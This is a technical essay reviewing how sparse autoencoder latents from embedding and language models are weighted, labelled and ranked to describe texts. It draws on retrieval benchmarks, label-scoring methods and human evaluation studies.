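| Activation ÷ own maximum × IDF | 0.08 | 1.15 | 4.24 | 0.55 | Bridges, roads, llamas, news |
| Activation, cut-off at 50% | – | 4 | 2 | 0.3 | Roads, bridges, llamas |
| Activation − average in other road stories | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.3 | Bridges, llamas, news, roads |
| PMI | 0.11 | 2.30 | 5.30 | 6.91 | Llamas, bridges, roads, news |
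| Share × PMI | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.17 | Bridges, roads, llamas, news |
| Relevance, $\lambda = 0.5$ | −0.31 | 0.59 | 1.74 | 1.60 | Bridges, llamas, roads, news |
| FREX, $\omega = 0.5$ | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Roads and bridges, then news and llamas |

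## What do search experiments show about the weights?

The best order is easy to see with four invented latents, but real passages have dozens, so researchers need an outside standard for judging the weights. Search provides one, because a search system that compares texts latent by latent needs a weight for each latent they share. If the weights pick out what is distinctive about a passage, they should also help the system find that passage when someone asks about it.

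Park and colleagues give the example of a query about when a pregnant woman's womb rises above the pelvis, for which the correct passage describes the uterus growing like a balloon. The query and the passage share latents labelled "Uterine anatomy and health significance" and "Pregnancy milestones and fetal development anxieties", but also "Growth and development in various contexts" and "Concept of elevation and progress". A passage about rising house prices might well share the last two with the query. Such passages could outrank the correct one unless the first two latents are given more weight.

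Tests of this kind take little work, because collections like MS MARCO come with thousands of queries and their correct passages. But they are only indirect tests of how well latents are ranked, since they measure where passages come in the search results.

Two measures recur. For MRR@10, one takes the reciprocal of the rank of the first correct text (1 for first place, 1/2 for second, and 0 if the top ten contain none) and averages over all queries. nDCG@10 also allows for several correct texts and for degrees of relevance. If $g_r$ is the relevance of the text at rank $r$, the score for a query is

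$$\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{r=1}^{10}\frac{g_r}{\log_2(r+1)},$$

where $Z$ is the value the sum would have if the texts were in the best possible order. A query whose only correct text comes third scores 0.33 on MRR@10 and 0.5 on nDCG@10.

### Concept-level search with and without weights

Park's search method, Concept-Level Sparse Retrieval (CL-SR), adds up the latents that a query $q$ and a passage $d$ share:

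$$s(q,d)=\sum_{i\,\in\, q\cap d} f_q(i)\,f_d(i)\,\mathrm{idf}_i$$

Here $f_d$ is the passage's activation after BM25's saturation and length correction, and $f_q$ is the query's activation after saturation only. For comparison, Park and colleagues ran dot-product scoring on the raw activations, without weights.

| Test | Index | Weighted | Dot product | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, MRR@10 | Economical | 0.343 | 0.274 | 20.1% |
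| | More accurate | 0.368 | 0.316 | 14.1% |
| TREC 2019, nDCG@10 | Economical | 0.643 | 0.530 | 17.6% |
| | More accurate | 0.686 | 0.587 | 14.4% |
| TREC 2020, nDCG@10 | Economical | 0.593 | 0.494 | 16.7% |
| | More accurate | 0.634 | 0.562 | 11.4% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. Six of the eight percentages that the paper prints for this experiment differ slightly from the values its own scores give. Dropping the weights had less effect on whether the correct passage appeared at all, so the weights mostly improve the order near the top. On MS MARCO, the share of correct passages in the first thousand results fell from 95.4% to 90.8% in the economical index and from 96.9% to 93.4% in the other.

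Park and colleagues tuned the constants of the weighted formula on the same MS MARCO queries they used to score it. The dot product has no constants to tune, so the weighted formula has an unfair advantage on MS MARCO. But its gain over the dot product is nearly as large on the TREC queries, which they did not use for tuning, so tuning can't explain much of the gain.

It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from IDF, because the dot-product variant, which the paper labels as the one without IDF, also lacks saturation and length correction. Saturation alone can greatly reduce a generic latent's advantage. On the 1960s passage, latent 8033, the "definitions" latent, was 5.5 times as active as latent 8983, which is about benchmarks of 1960. With the economical index's setting of $k_1 = 0.6$ and a passage of average length, it would count only 1.5 times as much before IDF is applied.

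The length correction may also contribute to the improvement. Its constant $b$ normally lies between 0 and 1, but the tuned values were 1.75 for the efficient index and 3.0 for the more accurate one. With $b = 3$, the correction turns negative for any passage whose total activation is below two thirds of the average. A weak activation can then count for far more than it would in an average passage. Such extreme values are hard to justify in principle, and they make it unclear how much of the improvement is due to rarity. Running CL-SR without IDF and with everything else unchanged would measure rarity's contribution.

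The lists also differ from the search experiment in that Park and colleagues multiply IDF by the plain activation, without saturation. Applying the economical index's saturation to the 1960s passage would not change the order of its five published latents, but it would rank the imagined llama latent above the income latent, as the square root would. A formula that does well in search can therefore still make the list worse.

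### How much do the latents themselves contain?

Part of the dot product's weakness comes from how it compares latents. Park and colleagues also rebuilt every vector from its latents and searched with the rebuilt vectors in the ordinary way. On MS MARCO, this gave an MRR@10 of 0.328 with the SAE behind the economical index and 0.371 with the SAE behind the more accurate index, compared with 0.411 for SimLM's original vectors.

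The economical SAE's latents thus supported a score of 0.328 when the decoder combined them, 0.274 when the system multiplied them one by one, and 0.343 when it weighted them first. The product of two rebuilt vectors contains the terms

$$\sum_{i,j} z_{q,i}\,z_{d,j}\,(d_i\cdot d_j),$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder column of latent $i$. Two different latents with similar directions can therefore match each other, whereas the dot product on latents counts only exact matches. The weighted version counts only exact matches too, and it still did slightly better than the rebuilt vectors, even though the index had dropped some of each passage's latents. With the other SAE, the two were about level.

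CL-SR already had a BM25-style formula in 2025 and used the dot product only as a variant for comparison. The later experiments are therefore better read as tests of the same idea on other models and other kinds of data, although two later papers, by Clavié and colleagues and by Han and colleagues, describe the dot product as CL-SR's scoring method.

### A formula that helps SAE latents and hurts SPLADE

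Clavié and colleagues ran a more demanding test, because they trained their SAEs on general web text rather than on the passages they later searched. They compared BM25 with the dot product for Nomic's latents and for SPLADE-v3, a version of the search model that weights ordinary words. The scores are nDCG@10.

| Collection | Latents, BM25 | Latents, dot product | SPLADE, BM25 | SPLADE, dot product |
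|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance questions (FiQA) | 0.382 | 0.194 | 0.318 | 0.380 |
| Covid research (TREC-COVID) | 0.783 | 0.747 | 0.583 | 0.732 |
| Web questions (NQ) | 0.577 | 0.273 | 0.417 | 0.587 |
| Two-step questions (HotpotQA) | 0.732 | 0.372 | 0.594 | 0.692 |
| Entity search (DBPedia) | 0.436 | 0.321 | 0.362 | 0.450 |
| Average | 0.582 | 0.381 | 0.455 | 0.568 |

Without BM25, the latents' average score falls by about a third. The score falls by about half on three of the five collections, but by only 5% on TREC-COVID. That collection has just 50 queries, and many articles are relevant to each, so even a crude score probably puts some relevant ones in the top ten.

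Tuning again explains little of the result. The BM25 constants for the latents were fitted to each collection, but the average is still about 0.573 when all five collections use the same default constants. As in the CL-SR experiment, the comparison removes IDF, saturation and length correction together, so it doesn't separate their effects.

BM25 has the opposite effect on SPLADE, lowering the average by a fifth. Clavié and colleagues say this is because the SAE's latents roughly keep the word-like frequency distribution that BM25 was designed for, while SPLADE, which penalizes using many terms, does not.

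I think a simpler account fits better: SPLADE's training includes the dot product.

Training a model for search lowers the weight of a common word that doesn't help separate relevant texts from irrelevant ones, until the dot product ranks texts well. Multiplying by IDF then corrects for rarity a second time, and saturation flattens useful differences between the learned weights. SAE training doesn't make activations small for directions that are useless for search, so the weighting has to be added afterwards.

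### Learning the weights instead

A third search model helps to decide between the two explanations. In *Learning Retrieval Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Formal, Louis and colleagues (2026) built SPLARE, which uses SAE latents but trains them for search, much as SPLADE trains its words. They kept an existing SAE with about 131,000 latents fixed and adjusted the language model beneath it, Llama 3.1 8B. SPLARE takes the logarithm of one plus each activation, keeps the maximum over the tokens, and scores texts with a plain dot product. Training pushes these scores towards those of a slower, more accurate ranking model and penalises activating many latents.

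SPLARE reached an MRR@10 of 0.408 on MS MARCO. On the five collections in the table above, it averages 0.600, compared with 0.381 for the dot product on Nomic's latents. These results show that SAE latents can work well with a dot product once training has adapted their activations to it. The gap doesn't measure the value of training, because Llama is a far larger model than Nomic.

Formal and colleagues also trained a word-based counterpart on the same Llama model. It tended to overuse a small group of terms, yet it scored 0.400 on MS MARCO with a dot product. Overusing a few terms therefore doesn't by itself make the dot product fail, which favours the explanation based on training over the one based on frequency curves.

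SPLARE has no separate table of weights to apply to another SAE's lists. Its learning is spread through the language model, whose activations have changed. Ranking a text's concepts by those activations would show which concepts matter for SPLARE's searches rather than what the original Llama represents.

Weighting also can't make up for a model's lack of search training. When Clavié and colleagues applied their method to BERT, a general language model not trained for search, it averaged 0.245 over 15 collections, compared with 0.526 with Nomic. Ordinary BM25 on words averaged 0.419.

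### Removing the most frequent latents

If IDF helps by suppressing generic latents, deleting them should do little harm. The last column of this table shows the additional loss per additional latent removed at each step of the pruning experiment by Clavié and colleagues.

| Removed | nDCG@10 | Total loss | Added loss per 100 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4095 | – | – |
| Top 1% (327 latents) | 0.4053 | 1.0% | 0.0013 |
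| Top 5% (1,638) | 0.3904 | 4.7% | 0.0011 |
| Top 10% (3,276) | 0.3755 | 8.3% | 0.0009 |

They conclude that the most saturated latents do little to tell texts apart, but that the other frequent latents help. The total losses fit this, since only the first cut causes almost no loss. Per latent, however, the top 1% contributed slightly more than the groups below them, so they are nearly useless only relative to how often they appear.

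That is the relevant comparison for a ranked list, because a latent takes up a place every time it appears. A latent that appears on nearly every list but improves search only slightly is a poor use of the space.

The experiment also used BM25 throughout. BM25 already gives such latents very little weight, so removing them was bound to change less than it would have under a dot product.

### Images, where the weights hardly matter

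Han and colleagues found a different result with images. They kept only the 16 strongest latents for each image and compared BM25 with dot-product scoring on seven collections. On most collections, the two methods differed by 2% or less in the share of queries whose top result showed the right category.

The two formulas probably measured quite different things. With sums this large, BM25 comes close to adding up the IDF weights of the shared latents and ignoring their strength, while the dot product uses strength and ignores rarity. Both did about equally well, which suggests that the identity of an image's 16 latents mattered most.

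Across the experiments, the weights matter less when the index keeps a smaller share of the active latents:

| Experiment | Share of active latents kept | Loss with a dot product |
|---|---|---|
| Clavié and colleagues, text | All | 35% |
| Park and colleagues, economical index | About 72% | 17–20% |
| Park and colleagues, more accurate index | About 51% | 11–14% |
| Han and colleagues, images | About 0.5% | Mostly 2% or less |

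One possible reason is that two unrelated texts share many common latents by chance. Each adds little to a dot product, but together they can outweigh a few informative matches. A short index makes this less likely. But the experiments differ in their models, data and measures, so the four rows are only a hint.

Short lists can still need weights. For example, latent 8033 would pass almost any activation cutoff and still rank first in the unweighted list for the 1960s passage.

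In Han and colleagues' searches of bird photographs, accuracy collapsed only at 128 latents per patch. The share of correct top results was still 48% with 32 latents and 40% with 64. The index grew from 35.8 to 140.6 megabytes, so these runs evidently didn't limit each image to 16 latents. All of them used BM25, so we can't tell from them whether the weights or the latents failed. A dot-product run with 128 latents would help, because if accuracy also collapsed without IDF, IDF couldn't be the cause.

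### Errors that search does not detect

Search results depend on latents and weights but not on labels. Shuffling all the labels in Park's SAE, so that the income latent was labeled "llamas", would leave every score in the tables unchanged but make the list of concepts useless to a reader.

Some errors in the ranking of latents also don't affect search results. If a generic latent has the same activation on every passage, it adds the same amount to every passage's dot-product score, so the search results don't change. But the same latent can rank first in every passage's unweighted list. It affects search only when its activation varies between passages, so search experiments may underestimate how much removing it helps a reader.

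The reverse error, in which IDF ranks an irrelevant latent too high, is even harder to detect because it affects search results only when the query activates the same latent. If the llama latent is active on one query in 10,000, the expected number of MS MARCO test queries that activate it is less than one out of 6,980. Thousands of passages could therefore have an irrelevant rare latent near the top of their lists with almost no effect on MRR@10.

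Leaving out a concept can even improve search results. In the archive of complaints about late deliveries, a system finds a particular complaint more easily if it ignores lateness, which all the complaints share, but an outsider reading its list of concepts would not learn that the complaint is about a late delivery.

An example from Formal and colleagues shows that a model can search well without producing a clear list of concepts. The query asks which coast has the bay where James Cook died, and the correct passage places Kealakekua Bay on the Kona coast of Hawaii. SPLARE ranked this passage third, and the word-based model ranked it seventeenth. The word-based model's four largest contributions to the match came from "Hawaii", "bay", "Hawai" and "Bay", from which a reader can infer most of the topic. SPLARE's top ten labels include bays, coasts and sailing, but none mentions Hawaii, and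 the fourth is "references to health and community support systems".

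## Where do the labels come from, and when do they mislead?

The label about health and community support in SPLARE's list may correctly describe a latent that has little to do with bays, or it may be the wrong label for a relevant latent. Readers can't tell which from the list alone.

Language models write most labels of this kind. O'Neill and colleagues cite an early example from 2023, in which Bills and colleagues showed GPT-4 texts that strongly activated a neuron and had it describe the neuron. Researchers have since applied the same idea to latents, but they differ in which texts they show the labelling model.

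### Two ways of writing a label

Park and colleagues label every latent that is active on at least one MS MARCO passage:

1. They find the 30 passages on which the latent is most active.
2. They give these to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, with the latent's activation after each passage.
3. They ask for the common pattern in one to eight words. The model may ignore uninformative passages, and it must not list several possible interpretations.

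Jiang and colleagues start from 61,521 existing labels for the 65,536 latents of their SAE. The rest may lack labels because Goodfire, the company that trained the SAE, removed many latents it considered harmful. Before drawing conclusions from a comparison of data sets, they write new labels for the top 200 latents:

1. They take ten documents on which the latent is active and ten on which it is not.
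2. In the active documents, they mark every token with a positive activation.
3. They ask a language model for the most specific property that the active documents share and the inactive ones lack. The model must also read the words before each mark, since the pattern may begin there.
4. They ask for a short label and a one-sentence description, and for a single property where possible.

The existing labels came from a similar comparison of ten random active phrases with ten random inactive ones.

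### What the strongest examples hide

Park's 30 passages are a tiny fraction of the passages that activate most latents. Latent 8983, about financial benchmarks of 1960, is active on roughly 14,000 passages, so its label depends on the top 0.2% of them. Latent 3486, "Fact-based encyclopedic descriptive prose", is active on about 1.5 million, so its label depends on the top 0.002%. If a latent responds strongly to one thing and weakly to another, the labelling model is given only examples of the first.

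In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3.1 70B label more than 500 latents from short excerpts chosen in different ways. They then tested each label on 100 excerpts that didn't activate the latent and 100 that did, ten from each decile of activation strength. Labels based on the strongest excerpts were better at ruling out inactive text, but they missed more of the active excerpts, especially the weakly active ones. A test that used only the strongest excerpts would not have revealed the misses on weakly active text. Labels based on the whole range missed fewer active excerpts, but some were too broad to mean much.

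According to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a typical procedure now samples texts from across the range of activation strengths and asks for a label of 10 to 20 tokens. Random sampling also includes weaker activations, but ten examples are too few to reliably show a latent's less common meanings. If a second meaning appears in 10% of the documents where the latent is active, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten examples shows it.

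### What inactive examples add

Suppose a latent is active on explanatory passages, most of them about wages. The label "explanatory text" might fit all of the active passages and 80% of the inactive ones, while "wages" might fit 90% of the active passages and 1% of the inactive ones. "Wages" is better at distinguishing active passages from inactive ones, with a difference of 89 percentage points rather than 20, but a labelling model given only active passages can't calculate these differences.

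Park's procedure has no inactive examples, which may be one reason labels like "Informative and descriptive prose across topics" are common in its lists. Some of those latents probably are generic, though. A broad label may well be accurate for a latent that is active on a sixth of all passages.

Random inactive passages mainly help rule out labels that are much too broad. Few of them mention wages, so they can't show whether the latent responds to wages in general or only to wages in the 1960s. To tell the two apart, the labelling model would need near misses, such as passages about wages in the 1980s on which the latent is inactive. Paulo and colleagues also say the choice of inactive examples in their tests could be improved.

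### When a correct ranking reads wrongly

Each label describes a latent's activity across a corpus, but a reader uses it to learn about one text. The llama latent, which ranked surprisingly high on the links about sunburn and typhoid, may be an example of this problem. Its label could be exactly right for the 30 passages that activate it most. But its activation on the links is probably weak, and Paulo's results suggest that such a label is least reliable when activation is weak. IDF makes the problem worse by moving such latents up the list.

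Some labels mix two meanings. For the query "when does the fall start", Park's method found the correct passage, while ordinary BM25 ranked one about the speed of falling objects higher. One latent shared by the query and the correct passage is labeled "Seasonal identity and feminine name trends". It probably responds to words like "Autumn" and "Summer", which are both seasons and women's names. If so, the label describes the latent well but is misleading about the query, which has nothing to do with names.

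Another label, sixth on the list for the links, gives several meanings of a word but leaves out the word: "Ambiguous term referencing band, contracts, and medical contexts". The word is presumably "cure", which would have been a more informative label by itself. Several of the links begin "How to cure", The Cure is a band, and a party to a contract can cure a breach.

A label can also be too narrow. When Jiang's group compared chatbot answers with imaginative rewrites of them, the latent with the largest difference was labeled "Groups gathering to share stories and experiences, especially in atmospheric or mysterious contexts". The latent separated the rewrites from the originals, but a reader would not guess from the label that they differed in tone.

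Near-duplicate labels waste space. One of Park's examples is a passage about April weather in Montego Bay, Jamaica, which gives temperatures and mentions the coming wet season. Its list begins:

| Label | Latent | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| "April average weather statistics and descriptions" | 11644 | 8.61 |
| "Location-focused demographic and geographic summaries" | 10567 | 5.36 |
| "Geographic location demographic and statistical summaries" | 13666 | 5.27 |
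| "Structured factual data on locations and services" | 10256 | 4.41 |
| "Detailed March weather summaries with temperature and sunshine data" | 18047 | 3.73 |
| "year-round tropical warm humid climate" | 16018 | 3.65 |

The second and third labels mean almost the same thing, and both mention demographics, which the passage doesn't discuss. A reader who sees only the top five labels misses the tropical climate.

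Finally, an accurate label may be irrelevant to what the reader wants to know. An embedding SAE could have a latent for passages that start with "P", like Sun's alphabet latents. If one passage in 25 starts with "P", the latent's IDF weight is 3.2, and a moderate activation would be enough to rank it high. The rank and the label would both be correct, but the reader would learn nothing about the passage's subject from them.

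### Testing a label on new text

To test a label, researchers usually give it to a second language model and see how well that model can predict the latent's activity on new text. Three versions are common:

- In simulation, the model predicts the activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual values.
- In detection, the model decides whether the latent is active anywhere in an excerpt.
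- In fuzzing, the model sees an excerpt with some tokens marked and decides whether the latent is active on the marked tokens.

A label that identifies the right word but not the context can score well in fuzzing and worse in detection. An example is the label "the word 'cure'" for a latent that is active only when the word refers to the band The Cure. Detection is the natural choice for an embedding SAE, which has no activations on individual tokens.

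Detection is also fairly cheap. Paulo and colleagues estimate that testing 100,000 latents on 100 excerpts each costs $588 with Llama 70B. At that rate, testing all 24,576 latents in Park's SAE would cost about $145, though full passages would cost more than Paulo's 32-token excerpts.

To compare the scores with human judgment, Paulo's group had people rate 81 labels on a four-point scale, from unrelated to the text to a full description of the activation. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, instead measured how stable the scores are. They scored about 250 latents repeatedly for each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one part of the procedure at a time. Their measure of reliability is

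$$\frac{\text{variance between latents}}{\text{variance between latents} + \text{variance within a latent}},$$

which is near 1 if each latent keeps its score and near 0 if the differences between latents are mostly noise. In the last two columns, the first number is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

| Test | Correlation with human ratings | Reliability with new examples | Reliability with a reworded label |
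|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.60 | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.86 / 0.93 |
| Detection | 0.59 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.82 / 0.93 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.35 / 0.16 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Fuzzing scores agree best with human judgments, but they change a lot when a label is reworded without changing its meaning, so van der Ben's group advises against using fuzzing alone. Rewording has little effect on detection scores, but a new random draw of examples can change which latents seem well labelled. With detection and simulation, the ten highest-scoring latents on one draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring on another about as much as expected by chance.

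These low values can arise even from modest errors if most labels have similar true scores. If the true scores differ by only about 0.03, and a new draw typically changes a score by 0.07, the reliability is only 0.16. A single test might still identify a very bad label, but it can't rank the reasonable ones. Averaging over several draws increases reliability. If the errors are independent, detection needs about five draws for Pythia and 13 for Apertus to reach a reliability of 0.5, the minimum that van der Ben's group recommends.

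A high score also doesn't guarantee a useful label. Jiang's group counts a latent as good if its label scores above 70%. One label that scores 80% begins "A statement about a subject's inherent qualities, characteristics, or established facts", which could apply to almost any encyclopedia article. It therefore helps to report separately how often a label fits texts that activate the latent and how often it fits texts that don't. The first rate shows how far a reader can trust the label, and the second shows how broad it is.

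A latent can be meaningful even when its label scores low. Paulo's group found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. This effect is easy to describe, but the texts that activate the latent have no simple description, and its label scored only 0.6 in detection.

One can also use scores to choose a label, by having a language model write several candidates and keeping the one that best predicts the latent's activity on held-out texts. Accurate labels matter particularly for HypotheSAEs, a 2025 method by Movva and colleagues. Peng and colleagues describe its purpose as finding concepts that predict a target variable, so an inaccurate label becomes an inaccurate hypothesis. Because scores depend heavily on which texts are sampled, a label may score best by luck. All candidates should therefore be tested on the same texts, and the winner should be tested again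 on new ones.

### Repairing the list for one passage

One can fix many of these problems for a single passage without relabelling the whole SAE. The simplest step is to show the words that activate each latent. With a token SAE, these words can be highlighted directly, though the cause of the activation may lie earlier in the text.

With an embedding SAE, one has to remove a sentence or replace a word, run the passage through the model again, and check how much the latent's activation falls. If replacing "cure" with "treat" in the links nearly eliminates the "ambiguous term" latent's activation, the list can show "cure" beside that label. It is best to compare activations before the threshold is applied, because a latent just above the threshold can disappear after a trivial change.

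Another option is to relabel the latent using examples from similar texts. Jiang's group relabelled all its latents on the Pile, a large general collection, and on chat data, and found that search improved on texts similar to those used for labelling. Labels affect search in their method, but not in Park's, because theirs chooses latents by comparing the query with the labels. To relabel a latent for a single passage, the best examples would be texts on the same subject in which the latent is about as active as it is in the passage.

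The labelling model can mistakenly describe the passage instead of the latent, as happened with Sun's context-binding latents when all the examples came from one text. Showing the model passages on the same subject that don't activate the latent makes this error less likely. The original label should also stay visible so that readers can see how the latent behaves in general.

Merging near-duplicates frees space, but the merged entry needs a score. In the Jamaican example, adding the scores of the two location latents gives 10.63 and puts them above April weather. Taking the higher score leaves them second with 5.36, and the tropical climate moves into the top five. Adding the activations makes sense if the latents' decoder directions are almost the same, because together they represent a larger amount of one direction. The merged latent also needs a new IDF weight, based on the passages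 where either original latent is active. If the directions differ or are unknown, taking the higher score is safer.

Similar labels are weak evidence that two latents are duplicates. In the example about pathogens, the query and the incorrect passage activate two different latents that share a label about definitions. Merging them would create a match that neither latent provides by itself. Before merging two latents, one should compare their decoder directions and check whether the latents tend to be active on the same texts.

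Jiang's group leaves the merging to the language model that turns the labels into hypotheses. They give the model an active and an inactive document with each label and instruct it to disregard any label that doesn't fit the marked tokens. The same check would work on a single passage, with the passage itself as the active document.

The list can show the uncertainty that remains about each label. For a sample sentence, Paulo and colleagues put each label's detection and fuzzing scores next to it. A label for feminine pronouns and nouns scores 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing, while one for nouns that refer to "people, places, ideas, or concepts" scores 0.68 and 0.56.

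Confidence in a label should have its own column rather than change the salience score. Suppose the most salient latent has a salience of 6.0 and a label with a detection score of 0.5, which is no better than chance, while the next has a salience of 3.5 and a label that scores 0.9. Multiplying salience by detection score gives 3.0 and 3.15, so the most salient latent falls to second place only because nobody has described it well. If it stays first with the note "label unreliable", the reader can see that something important in the passage is still unexplained.

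Ideally, the confidence would also depend on how strongly the latent activates on the passage. If the llama label fits 95% of the texts where the latent activates most strongly, but only 30% of those where it activates as weakly as it does on the links, the list for the links should show 30%.

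## Do the ranked lists tell people what a text is about?

A ranked list can fail even if every latent on it is coherent and every label is accurate, because the wrong latents may come first. Researchers test a latent by showing a judge several texts that activate it and asking whether the texts belong together. They test a label by checking whether it predicts which new texts activate the latent, as the detection scores do. The test of a list is whether people who see it learn what the text is about. Many published studies test latents and labels, but very few test lists.

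### Do the texts that activate a latent belong together?

In the intrusion test on SimLM, GPT-4.1 mini had to find the odd passage out without seeing a label or a list. Park and colleagues found that its accuracy fell as they let more latents be active:

| Average active latents per text | 32 | 48 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (chance is 10%) | 85.9% | 82.9% | 80.8% | 76.4% |

Of the four SAEs, the one with 128 active latents was the best at search and at reconstructing SimLM's vectors, but it was not the easiest to read. Park's group used the SAE with 32 active latents for its labels and lists.

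The test probably makes the latents look more coherent than they are, because the nine matching passages were the ones that activated each latent most strongly. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, drew their examples from the whole range of activation strengths. Each question had four short texts from the same decile of a latent's activations and one intruder, a text that did not activate the latent. The two researchers answered the questions themselves for 56 latents of a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time in the highest deciles. Random guessing would find it 20% of the time.

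In a variant, all five texts activated the latent, but one came from a different activation decile. When four texts were from the top decile and one was from the bottom, Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weakly activating text 51% of the time. Texts that activate a latent weakly thus often look different from those that activate it strongly. This matters for weighted lists because IDF can put a rare latent near the top even when it activates weakly.

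An average over latents is also a poor guide to the latents that readers see most often, because it counts rare and frequent latents equally. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, the study of a protein model, sampled latents evenly from three frequency bands and left out the most and least frequent ones. Only 61 of 141 latents beat chance at the 5% significance level. A protein model may be a much harder case than SimLM, but Park's group could have split its results by frequency in the same way.

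Language models seem to be reasonable substitutes for people in these tests. Paulo and Belrose report a rank correlation of 0.85 between their own scores and those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the people usually did better than the model. For labels, *C²R* (2026) compared three annotators with GPT-5-mini on 30 latents. The annotators and the model agreed on 97.3% of individual predictions, but the correlation between their scores was only 0.74. People and a model can therefore agree on most single answers and still disagree somewhat about which latents have good labels.

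People can also use a good label to tell similar texts apart. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three annotators read a latent's label and chose which of two similar texts activated it. With the best labelling method, they were right on an average of 43.67 of 50 latents, compared with 25 expected from guessing.

### Matching a list to its passage

Park's group tested whether people could identify a passage from its whole list. Six graduate students in machine learning, none of whom co-wrote the paper, saw the labels and IDF-weighted scores for one passage and had to pick that passage out of ten. The other nine were random passages from MS MARCO. Across 600 passages, the students chose correctly 94.3% of the time.

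That is 566 correct answers and 34 errors, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 92% to 96% if the answers are treated as independent. Six people are a small sample, so the uncertainty about readers in general is larger, especially for people who don't work in machine learning.

The result is good evidence that the lists contain information about their passages and that people can use it. But random distractors make the task easy. For example, the list of links about sunburn and typhoid, which includes llamas and foreclosure, comes from this test. Its distractors included passages about volcanoes, a cholesterol drug, the calories in a pizza and the city of San José. The first label, about meanings of "forehead", is enough to identify the right passage.

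One can work out how far a single label would get a reader. Suppose it fits the target and a share $q$ of all passages, and the reader guesses among the passages it fits. The expected accuracy with nine random distractors is

$$\frac{1-(1-q)^{10}}{10\,q}.$$

| Share of passages that the label fits | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.2%, the average for latents in Park's smaller index | 99% |
| 1% | 96% |
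| One in six, like "encyclopedic prose" | 50% |
| Half | 20% |

One accurate label of average rarity would therefore be enough to do better than the students did with a whole list. Some lists presumably had no such label, or had wrong labels that misled the students. Guessing from even a generic label is five times better than chance here. If the distractors were on the same subject as the target, a label might fit half of them, and the reader would need several labels to find the answer.

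The experiment had no unweighted condition, so it can't show that IDF helped the students. Park and colleagues support the weighting only with a frequency plot and the single 1960s passage. The weighting may have made little difference in this task. The list for the links includes scores down to 0.00, so it seems to contain every active latent. Without IDF, the students would have seen the same labels in a different order, and anyone who read the whole list would still have found "forehead".

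The students also saw the labels, the scores and the order together. If they mostly scanned the list for a distinctive word, neither the scores nor the order contributed much. Hiding the scores from some readers and shuffling the order for others would test whether either one helped.

### Predicting what the search model prefers

In a second test, the students saw a query and two passages, each with its weighted list, and predicted which passage SimLM had ranked higher. Park's group called a passage "retrieved" if it was in SimLM's first thousand results, and "positive" if it was an official answer to the query. The test used three kinds of pairs, with 100 pairs of each kind from TREC 2019 and another 100 from TREC 2020. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

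| Pair | Accuracy | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct passages, both retrieved | 90.3% | 85–94% |
| Two correct passages, only one retrieved | 93.8% | 90–96% |
| An incorrect passage that was retrieved and a correct one that was not | 92.1% | 88–95% |

The intervals assume one answer for each of 200 pairs. None of the three percentages equals a whole number of pairs out of 200, so Park's group may have averaged over students or collected more than one answer per pair. Either way, the differences between the three kinds are too small to interpret.

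The pairs with an incorrect retrieved passage are the most informative. SimLM made a mistake on each one, so a student who ignored the lists and chose the better answer to the query would nearly always have been wrong. The students must have relied on the lists. Some of the "incorrect" passages may have been reasonable answers, though, because Park's group counted everything except the official answers as incorrect. On the other two kinds of pairs, students could have got some right from the text alone, but the experiment had no condition without lists, so we can't tell how many.

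But the students may not have needed the labels, because the lists highlighted every latent that a passage shared with the query. In the published example, the query asks about the weather in Jamaica, and the passages describe April and October there. The latent for a tropical climate scores 13.24 on the query, 3.65 on the April passage and 9.29 on the October passage. The printed lists show two more latents that the query shares with the October passage and no others that it shares with the April passage. A student could therefore choose October from the highlights and scores without reading the labels.

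If we multiply the query's score by the passage's score for each highlighted latent and add the products, we get 48 for April and 130 for October. This is close to what Park's search method does. It would be useful to know how often this calculation predicts SimLM's choice. If it is right on about 92% of pairs, the students' accuracy shows that the latents and their values reflect SimLM's behaviour, but not that the labels helped anyone understand it.

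Matching a list to the right passage depends on the labels, because the candidate passages come without latents. The two tests therefore support different claims, one about describing a text and the other about predicting a search model's behavior. Neither test compares two ways of ordering the list.

### Short lists and known answers

A test of ranking needs short lists, so that a misranked latent can drop off the list. Jiang and colleagues tested lists of five, but for collections of text rather than single passages. They used film descriptions with known genres and chatbot answers that a model had written in known tones. For each genre or tone, they took the five latents whose frequency had risen most and had GPT-5 compare their labels with the known difference. It gave 1 for the same idea, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one.

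The average was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. For romance films, the top latent was labelled "Will they/won't they writing tropes", which counted as related. For musicals, the top latent's label was about constructing a creative scenario, which counted as unrelated. So short lists can recover a difference the researchers already know about. But Jiang's group tried only one way of ranking the latents here, and a method that finds what distinguishes two collections may not find what one passage is about.

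The closest published comparison of lists for single texts is by Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*. They averaged a model's token vectors over each turn of a conversation (one contribution by the user or the assistant), trained an SAE on the averages and compared its lists with those of an ordinary token SAE. For the token SAE, they summed each latent's activations and kept the 128 largest sums.

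One turn contains the incorrect claim that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The correct answer is 88. The turn-averaged SAE's latents for this turn included "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", while the token SAE's latents covered digits and arithmetic but not the error. For an outline of a blog post about car safety, the token SAE's latents included one for the word "design" but none for cars.

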